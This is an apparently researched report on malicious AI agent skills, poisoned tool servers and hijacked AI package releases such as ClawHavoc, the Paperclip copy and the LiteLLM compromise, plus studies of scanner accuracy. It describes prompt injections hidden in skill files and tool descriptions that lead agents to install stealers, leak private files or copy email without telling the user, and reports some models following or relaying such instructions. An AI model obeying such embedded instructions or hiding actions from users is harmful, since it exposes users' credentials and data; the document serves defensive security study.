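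Either the agent or the user can carry out such instructions. Trend Micro, a Japanese security company, studied 39 skills that required a fake command-line tool, and tested the trick on OpenClaw with two models. The agent recognised the trick and stopped when it used Claude Opus 4.5, but with GPT-4o it either installed the tool silently or kept asking the user to install it. The malware then showed a fake system window asking for the Mac's password, which a person still had to enter.

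Models newer than these two may refuse more often. But an agent that only partly accepts the instructions can do damage just by passing them on to the user, who may well follow a request from their own assistant that they would ignore in a stranger's email.

### ClawHavoc

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, calendars and messaging apps. It became very popular in early 2026, and its skill marketplace, ClawHub, soon offered thousands of skills. Antiy reports that anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there.

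The first malicious skill in Antiy's timeline is a Polymarket trading bot that the account aslaep123 published on 27 January. A few more followed over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts released 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account, hightower6eu. OpenSourceMalware also counted 386 but dated them from 31 January to 2 February, after an earlier batch of 28. It found that all of them used the same server. Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc.

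The attackers published many near-copies under plausible names, so that people searching for different things would find one. Koi counted 111 skills for cryptocurrency users, 57 for YouTube, 28 that claimed to keep software up to date and 17 that promised to connect the agent to Google's office programs. Another 29 had names such as "clawhubb", to catch people who mistyped the name of ClawHub's own tool.

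Antiy describes instruction files of 500 to 700 lines, probably written by an AI, that explained the supposed features in detail. In a section on prerequisites, the attackers claimed that the skill would not work without a helper program. For Windows, they supplied a password-protected archive on GitHub. Users could open it with the password printed beside the link, but automatic tools could not scan its contents. Mac users had to copy a command from a text-sharing site and paste it into the Terminal. The command displayed an official-looking web address while fetching a program from elsewhere.

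On Macs that program was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, Telegram conversations, the keys developers use to log in to servers, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows program recorded keystrokes. Atomic Stealer had spread earlier through pirated Mac software, so the new part was how it was delivered. Antiy suggests that technically skilled people were easy targets because anyone who sets up AI tools is used to installing helper programs.

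OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, responded by adding a reporting feature that hides a skill once three different users report it, and the marketplace's operators removed many of the malicious skills by hand. On 5 February, Antiy could still access 60 packages from one account, with a combined 14,285 downloads.

Published totals for the campaign differ because the companies counted different things. Oren Yomtov of Koi, working with his OpenClaw agent, checked the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones (about 12%), of which 335 belonged to ClawHavoc. Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages across ClawHub's upload history, including those already removed, so dividing its total by Koi's 2,857 would give a meaningless percentage. Two accounts had uploaded 90% of the packages Antiy counted, so the large total does not imply a large number of attackers.

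By 16 February, Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen to about 8%. Trend Micro found over 2,200 malicious skills on GitHub, where copies can remain after a marketplace removes the listing.

### Five skills that passed the new checks

After ClawHavoc, ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal and ClawScan and blocking any they identified as malicious. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that people could still download. Two of them, published on 17 May as assistants for the charting service TradingView, repeated the ClawHavoc method with a new server and a different password stealer. ClawHub's automatic audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other, although more than 300 skills in the original campaign had used the same false prerequisite.

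A third skill, omnicogg, contained an old ClawHavoc lure followed by 22 megabytes of meaningless characters. Many scanners skip very large files to save time, and VirusTotal reported this one clean. JFrog had described the skill publicly in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

The other two made money without installing malware. One, money-radar, offered advice on banks and brokerages to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and use the links in it, which earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could edit the list at any time, changing what every installed copy recommended. Many honest websites also earn commissions on links, but here the user believed that the agent had chosen the product on its merits.

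With the fifth skill, letssendit, agents put cryptocurrency into a common pool that the skill's operator controlled. The operator could buy a new token at the lowest price before the agents received any, then sell when outsiders mistook the agents' activity for real demand. Unit 42 calls this a pump-and-dump scheme. A scanner checking for password theft or hidden programs would have found little in either skill. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

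### Copied skills and bought stars

The ClawHavoc skills mostly had invented names, but in a later campaign, TrojanPony, the attacker copied popular skills. According to Tamindir's *Sahte Claude Code Projeleri, Bilgisayarınıza Trojan Bulaştırabilir*, the GitHub account 0xwilliamortiz published altered copies of Claude Code skills between 26 July and 1 August 2026. One was a supposedly improved version of ponytail, a skill that makes an agent write as little code as possible. The copies did what the originals did, so users had no obvious reason to suspect them, but they also contained a hidden Windows program.

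According to Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe*, the fake ponytail ran the program during installation, and a fake agents-council ran it every time the agent used the skill. The program was a renamed copy of the genuine, digitally signed updater for the text editor Notepad++. Like many Windows programs, the updater loads a library from its own folder, where the attacker had put a malicious library with the expected name. That library stopped Microsoft Defender from checking certain folders, then installed a trojan called MopsStealer, which downloaded a password stealer.

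AIR, the security company that uncovered the campaign, had found 487 malicious public repositories on GitHub by 26 November. Of these, 413 were copies of the false skills, 51 came from a fake PC version of the game *GTA VI*, and three were fake AI applications. The remaining 20 were real projects, and the attacker had used a developer's stolen access token to add malicious files to them. The attacker's original account was no longer on GitHub, but the copies remained.

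Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026) rightly warns that the figure of 487 counts repositories, not infected computers. On 29 November, one of the copies was still on skills.sh, a skills directory run by the web-hosting company Vercel. Three security scanners had passed that copy.

Five of the false skills reached GitHub's trending list, with 2,482 stars in total. One rose from 175 stars to 567 in a week. AIR believes the attacker bought the stars, which is plausible but unproven. Attackers can also add stars themselves. Netskope, another security company, describes an attacker who used throwaway GitHub accounts to star and copy a malicious project aimed at OpenClaw users. Because directories often show a skill's GitHub stars next to its name, a few hundred false stars can make the skill look trustworthy there too.

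### Changes after review

An attacker can also publish a harmless skill and make it malicious later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a copy of Paperclip, a popular open-source tool for managing AI agents. On 2 July 2026, someone using the name Karli registered a web address containing a misspelling of Paperclip's name and copied all of the tool's code on GitHub. The copy's skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July and were still identical to the originals, so a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with them.

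On 11 July Karli added a poisoned installation guide in seven places. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks and directed the agent to the guide only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. The guide instructed the agent to download and run a program that searched for passwords and access keys in more than 100 locations. It also presented Karli's copy as the only supported version and warned the agent against the real package. Other skills in the set referred the agent to the poisoned one, so even a skill without harmful instructions could lead the agent to it.

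That day the six skills on the trending list showed 46,600 installs combined. The whole family had passed 1.7 million installs by 2 August, when Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. The number of victims is unknown and probably far smaller, because one person may install several skills from the same set and the poisoned guide did nothing until an agent followed it.

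Karli also published two malicious packages on PyPI in July. Defenders identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the poisoned skills stayed up for three weeks. The same attacker was stealing the same kinds of secrets in both places, so the times give a fairly direct comparison of how closely people were watching each one. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names, apparently reserved for later attacks.

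Pinning to the version of 5 July would have protected a user from the poisoned guide, but it would not have helped in an experiment that AIR published in June 2026, because AIR never changed the skill itself. AIR presented its skill, brand-landingpage, as a way to build web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. It submitted the skill to a GitHub repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, which gave the skill the repository's star count. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

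The skill directed the agent to a web page for its set-up instructions. AIR controlled the page's address, which looked like it might belong to Google's tool, and at first pointed it to Google's real documentation. Every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, examined the skill's files and found them safe. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that instructed agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

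AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on company accounts. Nobody has confirmed this figure, and The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* points out that AIR was launching its own marketplace of managed skills at the time. The skills.sh page *brand-landingpage* (2026), probably for the same skill, shows 27,500 installs. That makes the claim more believable, but an install does not show that an agent later read the altered page.

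The method does not depend on the number. Anthropic's documentation already warned that a skill that fetches outside pages is risky because the pages can change after someone has checked the skill. Checking the linked page as well would help only until the attacker edited it. A company could instead keep a reviewed copy of the instructions, or require a person's approval before the agent runs anything it downloads.

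### Tool servers

Attackers spread fake tool servers much as they spread fake skills. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes FakeGit, an operation with about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or tool servers. The operation used copied projects and imitation developer profiles to lead people to archives containing a program that installed a password stealer. Public directories of AI tools carried more than 600 listings for these repositories, and some reproduced the attacker's installation page, including the download link.

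Island also tested whether agents would find the repositories without being given a link. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) reports that when asked for a free tool server for the retailer Walmart, Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended the same malicious one as their first choice. When asked for a skill for writing film-like prompts, Claude Code recommended a legitimate one, but in the same answer it included installation steps from a malicious one, including advice to click past a Windows security warning. In other runs, Claude Code examined the malicious skill more closely and refused to recommend it.

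In FakeGit, the "tool server" was mostly a pretext for a download. An attacker can also use a working tool server to attack an agent through the text the server sends. When an agent connects, the server supplies a list of its tools, with a name, a description and the required inputs for each. The agent's software includes this list in the model's input so that the model can select a tool. An attacker can hide a prompt injection in a description, and it reaches the model even if the model never calls that tool.

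Invariant Labs, a Swiss security company, demonstrated this in April 2025 with a tool described as adding two numbers. The description also contained instructions for the model to read private files on the user's computer and pass their contents to the tool as an extra input. To the user, the agent appeared to be doing a sum, and the answer could be correct. The approval window in the software Invariant tested did not show the full description or the complete input, so a user could approve the call without seeing the theft.

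A harmful description can also affect how the model uses other servers, because the model reads all the descriptions together. For example, an attacker could write a description for a server with no access to email that instructs the model to change the recipient's address on every message it sends through a trusted email server. Checking the email server would reveal nothing wrong with it.

Approving a server once offers limited protection, because the agent usually fetches the server's list of tools again when it reconnects. In another demonstration, Invariant's server first offered a harmless fact of the day. On a later launch, it supplied a malicious description that made the agent leak WhatsApp messages. Software can guard against this by storing a hash of the approved descriptions and asking the user to approve them again if they change. But if the server runs on its operator's machines,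 the operator can change what the tools do without changing their descriptions, and the hash would not reveal this.

In the postmark-mcp case of September 2025, a tool server stole email without deceiving the model. Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. Someone unconnected with it published the server on npm, and for fifteen versions the package only sent email as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. Such messages can contain invoices and password-reset links. The agent called the right tool with the right text, and the intended recipient got the email, so neither the conversation nor the result revealed the theft. The publisher later deleted the package from npm, but that didn't protect people who had already installed it.

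Like users of event-stream, users of postmark-mcp received malicious code in an update to a package that had worked. The event-stream attacker relied on another developer's reputation, while postmark-mcp's publisher built its own with the help of a well-known company's name. The malicious code in event-stream targeted one particular bitcoin wallet. The code in postmark-mcp stole email and did not need to select its victims, because every user had installed the package to send mail.

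Trusted browser extensions had already become malicious after someone else gained control of them. The developer of The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension with about two million users, sold it to an unknown buyer in 2020, and Google removed it as malware the following year. In December 2024 attackers tricked an employee of Cyberhaven, a data-security company, into giving them access to its extension, and browsers automatically installed the attackers' malicious version. If an update asks for significantly broader permissions, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees. A skill usually has no separate list of permissions, so an attacker who changes one can use everything the agent can reach without triggering a new permission request.

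## How common malicious skills are and how well scanners find them

Marketplaces now scan the skills they list. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the scanners flagged 46.8% of the skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Researchers who checked what suspicious skills do have usually confirmed well under 1% of all skills as malicious. Most of the gap arises because scanners flag actions that legitimate skills also perform, such as reading an access key or downloading a program.

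### Confirmed attacks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from skills.rest and SkillsMP, two directories of skills stored on GitHub. They searched each skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords or text that overrides the user's instructions, which left 4,287 candidates. They then ran every candidate in an isolated test environment stocked with fake passwords and recorded which files it opened and what it sent out. Two researchers examined the 762 that did something suspicious by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences.

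One actor published 85 of the 157 malicious skills (54.1%). Each imitated a different brand and included an assurance that it never transmitted users' passwords, but its instructions had the agent download and run a script from elsewhere.

The true number is higher than 157, because the researchers could only confirm behavior that appeared within a 60-second test. Some skills wait for a codeword or do harm only over several sessions. When the researchers reviewed 413 of the unconfirmed candidates by hand, about 2% were attacks that needed more than one session, which suggests roughly 80 more among all the candidates. Another 93% contained triggers that had not fired during the test. Legitimate software also has steps that run only under certain conditions, so these triggers don't prove an attack. But if nearly all of those skills were malicious, the share of malicious skills would be about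 4% instead of 0.16%, so the estimate depends heavily on how they are counted. The initial search would also have missed any attack that matched none of its patterns.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, tried to reuse the 157 skills but could retrieve only 57. When they reran the published detection program on those 57, it detected six. Some of the attackers' servers may have gone offline by then, leaving those skills with nothing to connect to. The original count is therefore supported largely by the first team's review and by the directories' removal of all 157 skills after looking at the evidence.

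Other teams have reached similar figures by other methods. Wang and colleagues built a tool that traces how data moves between a skill's instructions, settings and scripts, and applied it to 150,108 skills from seven marketplaces. It flagged 620, and the researchers confirmed 400 of these by hand, or 0.27% of the total. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) reports 131 confirmed malicious skills among 134,934, about 0.1%. The study's two reviewers examined 359 flagged skills and could not settle on a verdict for 121 of them, about a third, even though they could read each skill in full. A scanner's verdict therefore deserves some caution too.

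The share was much higher on ClawHub in early February 2026, around the time of the ClawHavoc campaign. Koi put it at about 12%. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that Snyk's researchers confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984, or 1.9%, but did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. The report also counts 1,467 skills with some kind of security weakness, which can be as ordinary as careless handling of a password. People often cite this figure incorrectly as the number of malicious payloads, as Wang and colleagues do.

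These percentages can change quickly because a few accounts publish most of the malicious skills. One attacker can multiply a marketplace's malicious share within days, and a moderator can reverse most of that increase by closing the attacker's account. For their test collection *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recovered 703 malicious skills that attackers had published on ClawHub. Two accounts had uploaded 81% of them, and 86% used the ClawHavoc trick of a false prerequisite.

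### Reading the project around a skill

Scanners also disagree with each other. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five of them on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

The researchers suspected that many alarms came from reading skills in isolation. A skill that requests a server password looks alarming alone, but less so inside a well-documented project for managing servers. They had gathered 238,180 different skills from the three marketplaces and GitHub, and selected those that both Cisco's scanner and their own, based on GPT-5.3, flagged as risky. They then took a random sample of 2,887 pairs, each a flagged skill and the GitHub project containing it, and used a language model to judge from parts of the project's documentation and code whether the skill belonged there. Only 15 pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious.

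The 0.52% is a share of flagged pairs, so it is not an estimate of how many skills are malicious. The sample also excluded ClawHub, where ClawHavoc took place, because ClawHub stores skills without a surrounding GitHub project. As a check, two people inspected 18 of the flagged projects and found them all harmless. This supports the view that most alarms are false, but 18 projects are too few to show that the method detects rare attacks.

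Attackers can also fake the context by copying a real project, as they did in the TrojanPony campaign and the Paperclip case. Those skills would have fitted their surroundings very well, so reading the project is more useful for clearing honest developers than for catching careful impostors.

### Why most alarms are false

When malicious skills are rare, even a scanner that catches nearly all of them can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that exactly 157 of Liu and colleagues' 98,380 skills are malicious, and that a scanner catches 99% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It would find about 155 of the 157 but also flag about 4,900 of the 98,223 harmless skills, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct. Catching the other two malicious skills would barely change that percentage. For half of its alarms to be correct, the scanner could wrongly flag only about 0.16%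 of harmless skills.

Most existing scanners do worse than this imaginary one. Guo and colleagues tested nine tools, some in more than one setting, on 3,944 malicious skills and on 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, which they assumed were harmless. The malicious set included the 703 published by attackers. A language model had written most of the rest, and the researchers kept only those whose attack worked when a real agent ran them. The last column below applies each scanner's measured rates to the example of 157 malicious skills in 98,380.

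| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Share of alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 0.7% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 0.4% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 26% |

VirusTotal's false-alarm rate is low partly because the researchers chose harmless skills that it had, in effect, already cleared. All 4,000 had passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal. Holzbauer and colleagues found that VirusTotal flagged 36% of the skills it had scanned on ClawHub as a whole.

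VirusTotal also did much better on the 703 skills from real attackers, catching 87.9%. Most of these led to known malware, which an antivirus service is good at recognising, but it caught only 9% of the 33 real skills that stole passwords or keys. A vendor that tests its scanner only on past campaigns can easily overestimate how well the scanner works.

The table may overstate the false-alarm rate across a whole marketplace. Wang and colleagues' tool wrongly flagged 5% of the popular skills in their own test set, but the 220 unconfirmed alarms in their large scan amount to only 0.15% of the skills. Popular skills may do more things that look risky. The researchers point out that the rarity of malicious skills still made the tool's alarms less reliable. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills, 95% of the alarms were right, compared with 65% in the large scan.

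A scanner with many false alarms can still be useful for deciding what to review first. In the worked example, a flagged skill is about 19 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random, and reviewers have roughly 5,000 skills to read instead of 98,380. But if a marketplace treated every alarm as proof that a skill is malicious, it would block thousands of honest developers or teach users to ignore its warnings.

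### Attacks that a file scan misses

A scanner examines a skill as it is at the time of the scan. AIR's experimental skill passed every scanner, according to The Next Web, but it took its instructions from a web page that AIR later replaced. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills, and 21% of the confirmed malicious ones, depended on outside material that could change what the agent did. A skill from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, told agents to check for new instructions every few hours. Nobody had shown it to be malicious, but Moltbook's operator, or anyone who broke into its site, could have redirected the agents of 1.5 million users without publishing a new skill.

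A skill's own files are less likely to change unnoticed than a tool server's code. According to a paper by the security company Noma, summarised in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), skills are usually fixed files that a user has to update by hand. Many tool servers are instead set up so that the agent fetches the newest version each time it loads them.

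Harm can also depend on how the parts of a skill work together. Wang and colleagues describe a skill presented as a tool for diagnosing connection problems. Its instructions had the agent prepare a bundle of diagnostic files, a settings file added the user's cloud password file to the bundle, and a script uploaded the bundle to a server. Each step is normal in support software, and a scanner that checks one file at a time would detect only a file being read or an upload.

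Plain-language instructions are harder still for scanners to judge, because the same sentence can be legitimate in one skill and an attack in another. Liu and colleagues found an email skill that told the agent to copy every message to an outside address and not to mention it. A company might have good reason to archive all its mail this way, so the scanner also has to determine whether the skill's description would lead a user to expect the copying. Guo and colleagues think this is why most scanners did worse on attacks made of instructions than on attacks made of code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 36% of the skills that added biased or false material to an agent's answers, and Cisco's scanner caught 32%, even with a language model's help.

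Attackers use such instructions widely. Liu and colleagues found 84% of the suspicious features in the malicious skills they studied in the SKILL.md file rather than in scripts. *Plug and Pray*, a November 2026 report by OX Security, offers further evidence. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 26% of the skills OX flagged contained prompt injection or a related attack through a tool's text, 44% told the agent to send data out, and none ran code on installation. OX sells security products, and these percentages cover only the skills it chose to flag, so they don't measure how common malicious skills are.

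Etteib and colleagues tried to help a language model find the few harmful lines in a long, mostly harmless skill. A small model first reads the whole text, and the researchers measure how much weight it gives each passage. They expected harmful instructions to rank high, because an agent has to give an instruction weight to follow it. A larger model then judges only the five highest-ranking passages. This method found 68 of 82 disguised malicious skills, while the same larger model found 37 when it read each skill in full. The method mostly missed short installation commands inside longer passages. The 82 skills came from those that one of the two methods had already flagged, which gave the passage-ranking method an advantage in the comparison and excluded any attack that both missed.

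### What marketplaces check, and what removal achieves

ClawHub hosts skills itself and checks them with VirusTotal and a scanner based on a language model. Skills.sh shows results from three outside companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk. SkillsDirectory reviews submissions and says it applies more than 50 rules. Wang and colleagues still found 262 previously unreported malicious skills on these three marketplaces, 230 of them on ClawHub. The marketplaces had not confirmed the findings when the researchers published them.

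Skills.sh has no submission step at which a reviewer could stop a skill. According to Holzbauer and colleagues, the site lists a skill after someone installs it with the site's command-line tool, if usage reporting is on. The tool downloads the files directly from GitHub, so whoever controls the GitHub address controls what users receive.

If a developer renames a GitHub account, a stranger can register the old name, recreate the project and take over the skill. Unit 42 did much the same with abandoned model names on Hugging Face. GitHub blocks reuse of a project's name only if the project was popular enough.

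Holzbauer and colleagues registered the abandoned account names and checked whether GitHub would let them recreate the projects, but didn't recreate any. They found seven projects open to takeover, which supplied 121 skills on skills.sh and SkillsDirectory. They kept the names so that no attacker could register them. Most of the skills had few users. Among those with download figures, the median was 25 downloads, though one had 2,032. There may be more vulnerable projects, because the researchers had to register accounts by hand and tested only projects with at least five stars. ClawHub isn't exposed to this attack because it distributes its own copies of skills, and the researchers advised the other two marketplaces to do the same.

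Marketplaces remove malicious skills when somebody reports them, though not always promptly. Liu and colleagues found 157 malicious skills, all of which were later removed, but they estimate that the skills had been available for three months by then. Eight of the 76 that Snyk found were still on ClawHub when it published its report. As with postmark-mcp, removing a skill does not help people who have already installed it, and a thief can use a stolen password until its owner changes it.

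Marketplaces could catch the largest campaigns earlier by comparing new skills with one another, without judging anyone's intentions. This would have exposed the 85 brand imitations, which shared 26 identical lines. Attackers could respond by having a language model reword each copy, but that would take at least some effort. Checks before publication might also catch most malicious tool servers, since OX reports that 82% of them were malicious in the first version it saw. Such checks would not have stopped the Paperclip copy, which was harmless when skills.sh first listed it. To stop attacks like that, a marketplace has to distribute a fixed copy and scan each change before users get it.

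There are too many skills for people to read them all. Later in 2026, Liu and colleagues found more than 1.2 million, 12.6 times as many as in January. But reading the project surrounding a flagged skill cost Holzbauer and colleagues less than one cent per skill. A marketplace could afford to do this for every flagged skill and pay people to examine those that still look suspicious, along with any that fetch instructions from elsewhere.

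## Hijacked releases of AI packages

A marketplace's review of new skills from unknown publishers does little against an attacker who releases malware under the name of a package that thousands of companies already use. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) notes that most malware on PyPI, the Python package registry, arrives as new packages, often with names close to popular ones. In 2026 attackers also put malware into established AI packages, including LiteLLM and Microsoft's agent-framework, and users received it as the next version.

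To publish a malicious version of a package, an attacker usually needs the project's publishing token. Many projects keep this token in their build pipeline, where third-party tools can often read it. An attacker who alters one popular tool can therefore collect secrets from every project that runs it, and some of those secrets will be publishing tokens. The attacker can then build the malicious version anywhere and upload it, and the registry accepts it because the token is valid. The project's public source code is unchanged, so reviewing it would not reveal the attack.

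### Two earlier cases

In December 2022, the nightly test version of the machine-learning library PyTorch depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own registry. Someone uploaded a package with the same name to PyPI, and for about five days Python's installer downloaded the public copy, which collected files and login keys from the machines that installed it. The attacker used Birsan's dependency confusion for a real theft and did not need a token. PyTorch's regular releases were unaffected.

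The attack on Ultralytics in December 2024 was closer to those of 2026. Ultralytics makes YOLO, widely used software for recognising objects in images. An attacker proposed a change to the project from a branch with commands hidden in its name, and the project's pipeline ran the commands. Two releases then went out containing a cryptocurrency miner. Ultralytics published a clean version, but nobody had cancelled a PyPI token stolen in the first break-in, and within days the attacker used it to publish two more malicious releases.

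### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy, made by Aqua Security, is a free scanner that searches software for known vulnerabilities. According to the company's *Update* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's pipeline in late February 2026 and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some, and the attackers kept their access.

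At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers used it to move 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, the step that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines, and all seven tags of setup-trivy, which installs it. (Aqua's advisory gives the first number as 76 in one place and 75 in another.) Projects that referred to these tags ran the attackers' code at their next build, as users of tj-actions had a year earlier. The attackers also made Trivy's release system publish a malicious version of the scanner itself, 0.69.4.

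For each tag, the attackers copied the author, dates and message of the commit it had previously pointed to, so the project's history looked normal at a glance. A closer look would have shown that the copies lacked the originals' GitHub signatures, and that commits supposedly from 2021 or 2022 came directly after one from March 2026. GitHub also displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the moved tags, perhaps because the attackers had locked the releases after changing them. Aqua advises users to ignore the badge and pin to a full commit hash.

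The altered step stole secrets first and then ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. On GitHub's runners, it searched memory for secrets, as the tj-actions code had done, but it encrypted them and sent them to an address that looked like Aqua's rather than printing them in the build log. If the transfer failed, it tried to upload them to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account. The malware carried the name "TeamPCP Cloud stealer", after a known criminal group. Aqua considers the attribution plausible, though somebody else could have planted the name.

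LiteLLM's pipeline was among those that ran the altered scanner. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the company used Trivy in its security checks. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the pipeline ran on CircleCI, a build service separate from GitHub, so LiteLLM probably downloaded the malicious scanner rather than one of the moved tags. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* concludes that the scanner sent out credentials that the attackers later used to publish LiteLLM releases. PyPI also traces the attack to a token exposed through Trivy, and gives the same cause for malicious releases of telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services.

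On 24 March, five days after the tags moved, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI. Researchers at the security company Endor Labs found malicious code in the release that was not in LiteLLM's GitHub repository, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. The code searched the user's machine for passwords, login keys and access to cloud accounts. Within a week, the attackers had used a secret stolen from LiteLLM to attack its users, whereas HashiCorp found no sign that anyone had misused the key exposed in the Codecov breach.

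### Code that runs whenever Python starts

In version 1.82.7, the attackers put the stealer in the part of LiteLLM that runs as a server. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that the stealer ran only when a program imported (loaded) that part, so people who used LiteLLM in other ways could have it installed without running the stealer. Version 1.82.8 added a file that let the stealer run even if that part was not imported.

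Each time Python starts, it reads every file ending in .pth in the folder where it keeps installed packages. These files mostly list more folders to search for packages, but Python executes any line that begins with "import". Legitimate packages use this feature to set themselves up early. A malicious package can add a .pth file containing such a line when the user installs it. Its code then runs whenever anyone starts Python in that environment, even to run a script that doesn't use the package.

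Uninstalling the bad version with pip, Python's standard installer, runs the malware again because pip is itself a Python program. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that after a later attack, LiteLLM told users to delete the startup files by hand before uninstalling the package.

The startup file also led to the malware's discovery. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026), it accidentally set off a "fork bomb", in which each process starts more processes until the computer runs out of resources. Every new Python process read the startup file and launched the malware again. Researchers at the company FutureSearch found the malware at 11:48 UTC, after the fork bomb had crashed their system. A side effect of running code alerted them, as slow logins had alerted Freund, and a better-tested stealer might have gone undetected for longer.

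### Forty minutes or five hours

LiteLLM said in its statement that the two versions were live for about 40 minutes. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours, and LiteLLM told users to check anything installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, a window of more than five hours. Some of these figures measure different things, but the 40-minute figure is almost certainly wrong.

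The malicious LiteLLM versions were available on PyPI for much longer than 40 minutes. The first was uploaded at 10:39, and FutureSearch found the malware at about 11:49. PyPI's record shows that it received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. The download figures also rule out a 40-minute window. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, but LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, which would make only 68,000 in 40 minutes even if every user had fetched the newest version.

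PyPI's figure deserves the most trust because PyPI imposed the quarantine. Snyk's estimate is less than half an hour longer. The five-hour window runs until the packages were deleted. LiteLLM's two founders explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) that the company and PyPI had deleted them by 16:00. Worried users can sensibly check that whole window, but PyPI was no longer distributing the malware for most of the second half.

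Trivy had several exposure windows because the attackers altered several components. According to Aqua's timeline, the team contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC, roughly three hours after it began, but Aqua's list of affected components gives later end times.

| Component | Exposed (UTC) | Duration | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 to 21:42 | 3 h 20 min | Aqua Security |
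| setup-trivy | 19 March, 17:43 to 21:44 | 4 h 1 min | Aqua Security |
| trivy-action | 19 March, 17:43, to 20 March, 05:40 | 11 h 57 min | Aqua Security |
| LiteLLM, until quarantine | 24 March, from 10:39 | 2 h 32 min | PyPI |
| LiteLLM, until deletion | 24 March, 10:39 to 16:00 | 5 h 21 min | LiteLLM |

Even the longest of these does not cover 22 March, when the attackers got back in and published two more malicious Trivy versions on Docker Hub, a public store of ready-to-run software images. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) therefore warns customers who downloaded certain Trivy images between 19 March and the early hours of 23 March.

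PyPI estimates from download counts that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs did not specify a version and so took the latest. Pinning protected the rest, along with users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which fixes its dependencies to known versions.

For people who want new versions, PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore anything published in, say, the last three days. This would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM versions. A cooldown delays security fixes too, although two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, exempt them by default. It also relies on someone else finding the malware in the meantime. FutureSearch found the LiteLLM malware by running the new version. If everybody waited three days, detection would depend on the researchers who scan new releases for PyPI.

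### Counting the victims

One company's pipeline may install the same package hundreds of times a day, so the 119,000 downloads from PyPI do not mean 119,000 victims. In August 2026 the security company CloudSEK estimated that close to 2,500 organisations were exposed, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Another company, Hudson Rock, analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. The two numbers are so close that both may come from this archive, in which case neither confirms the other.

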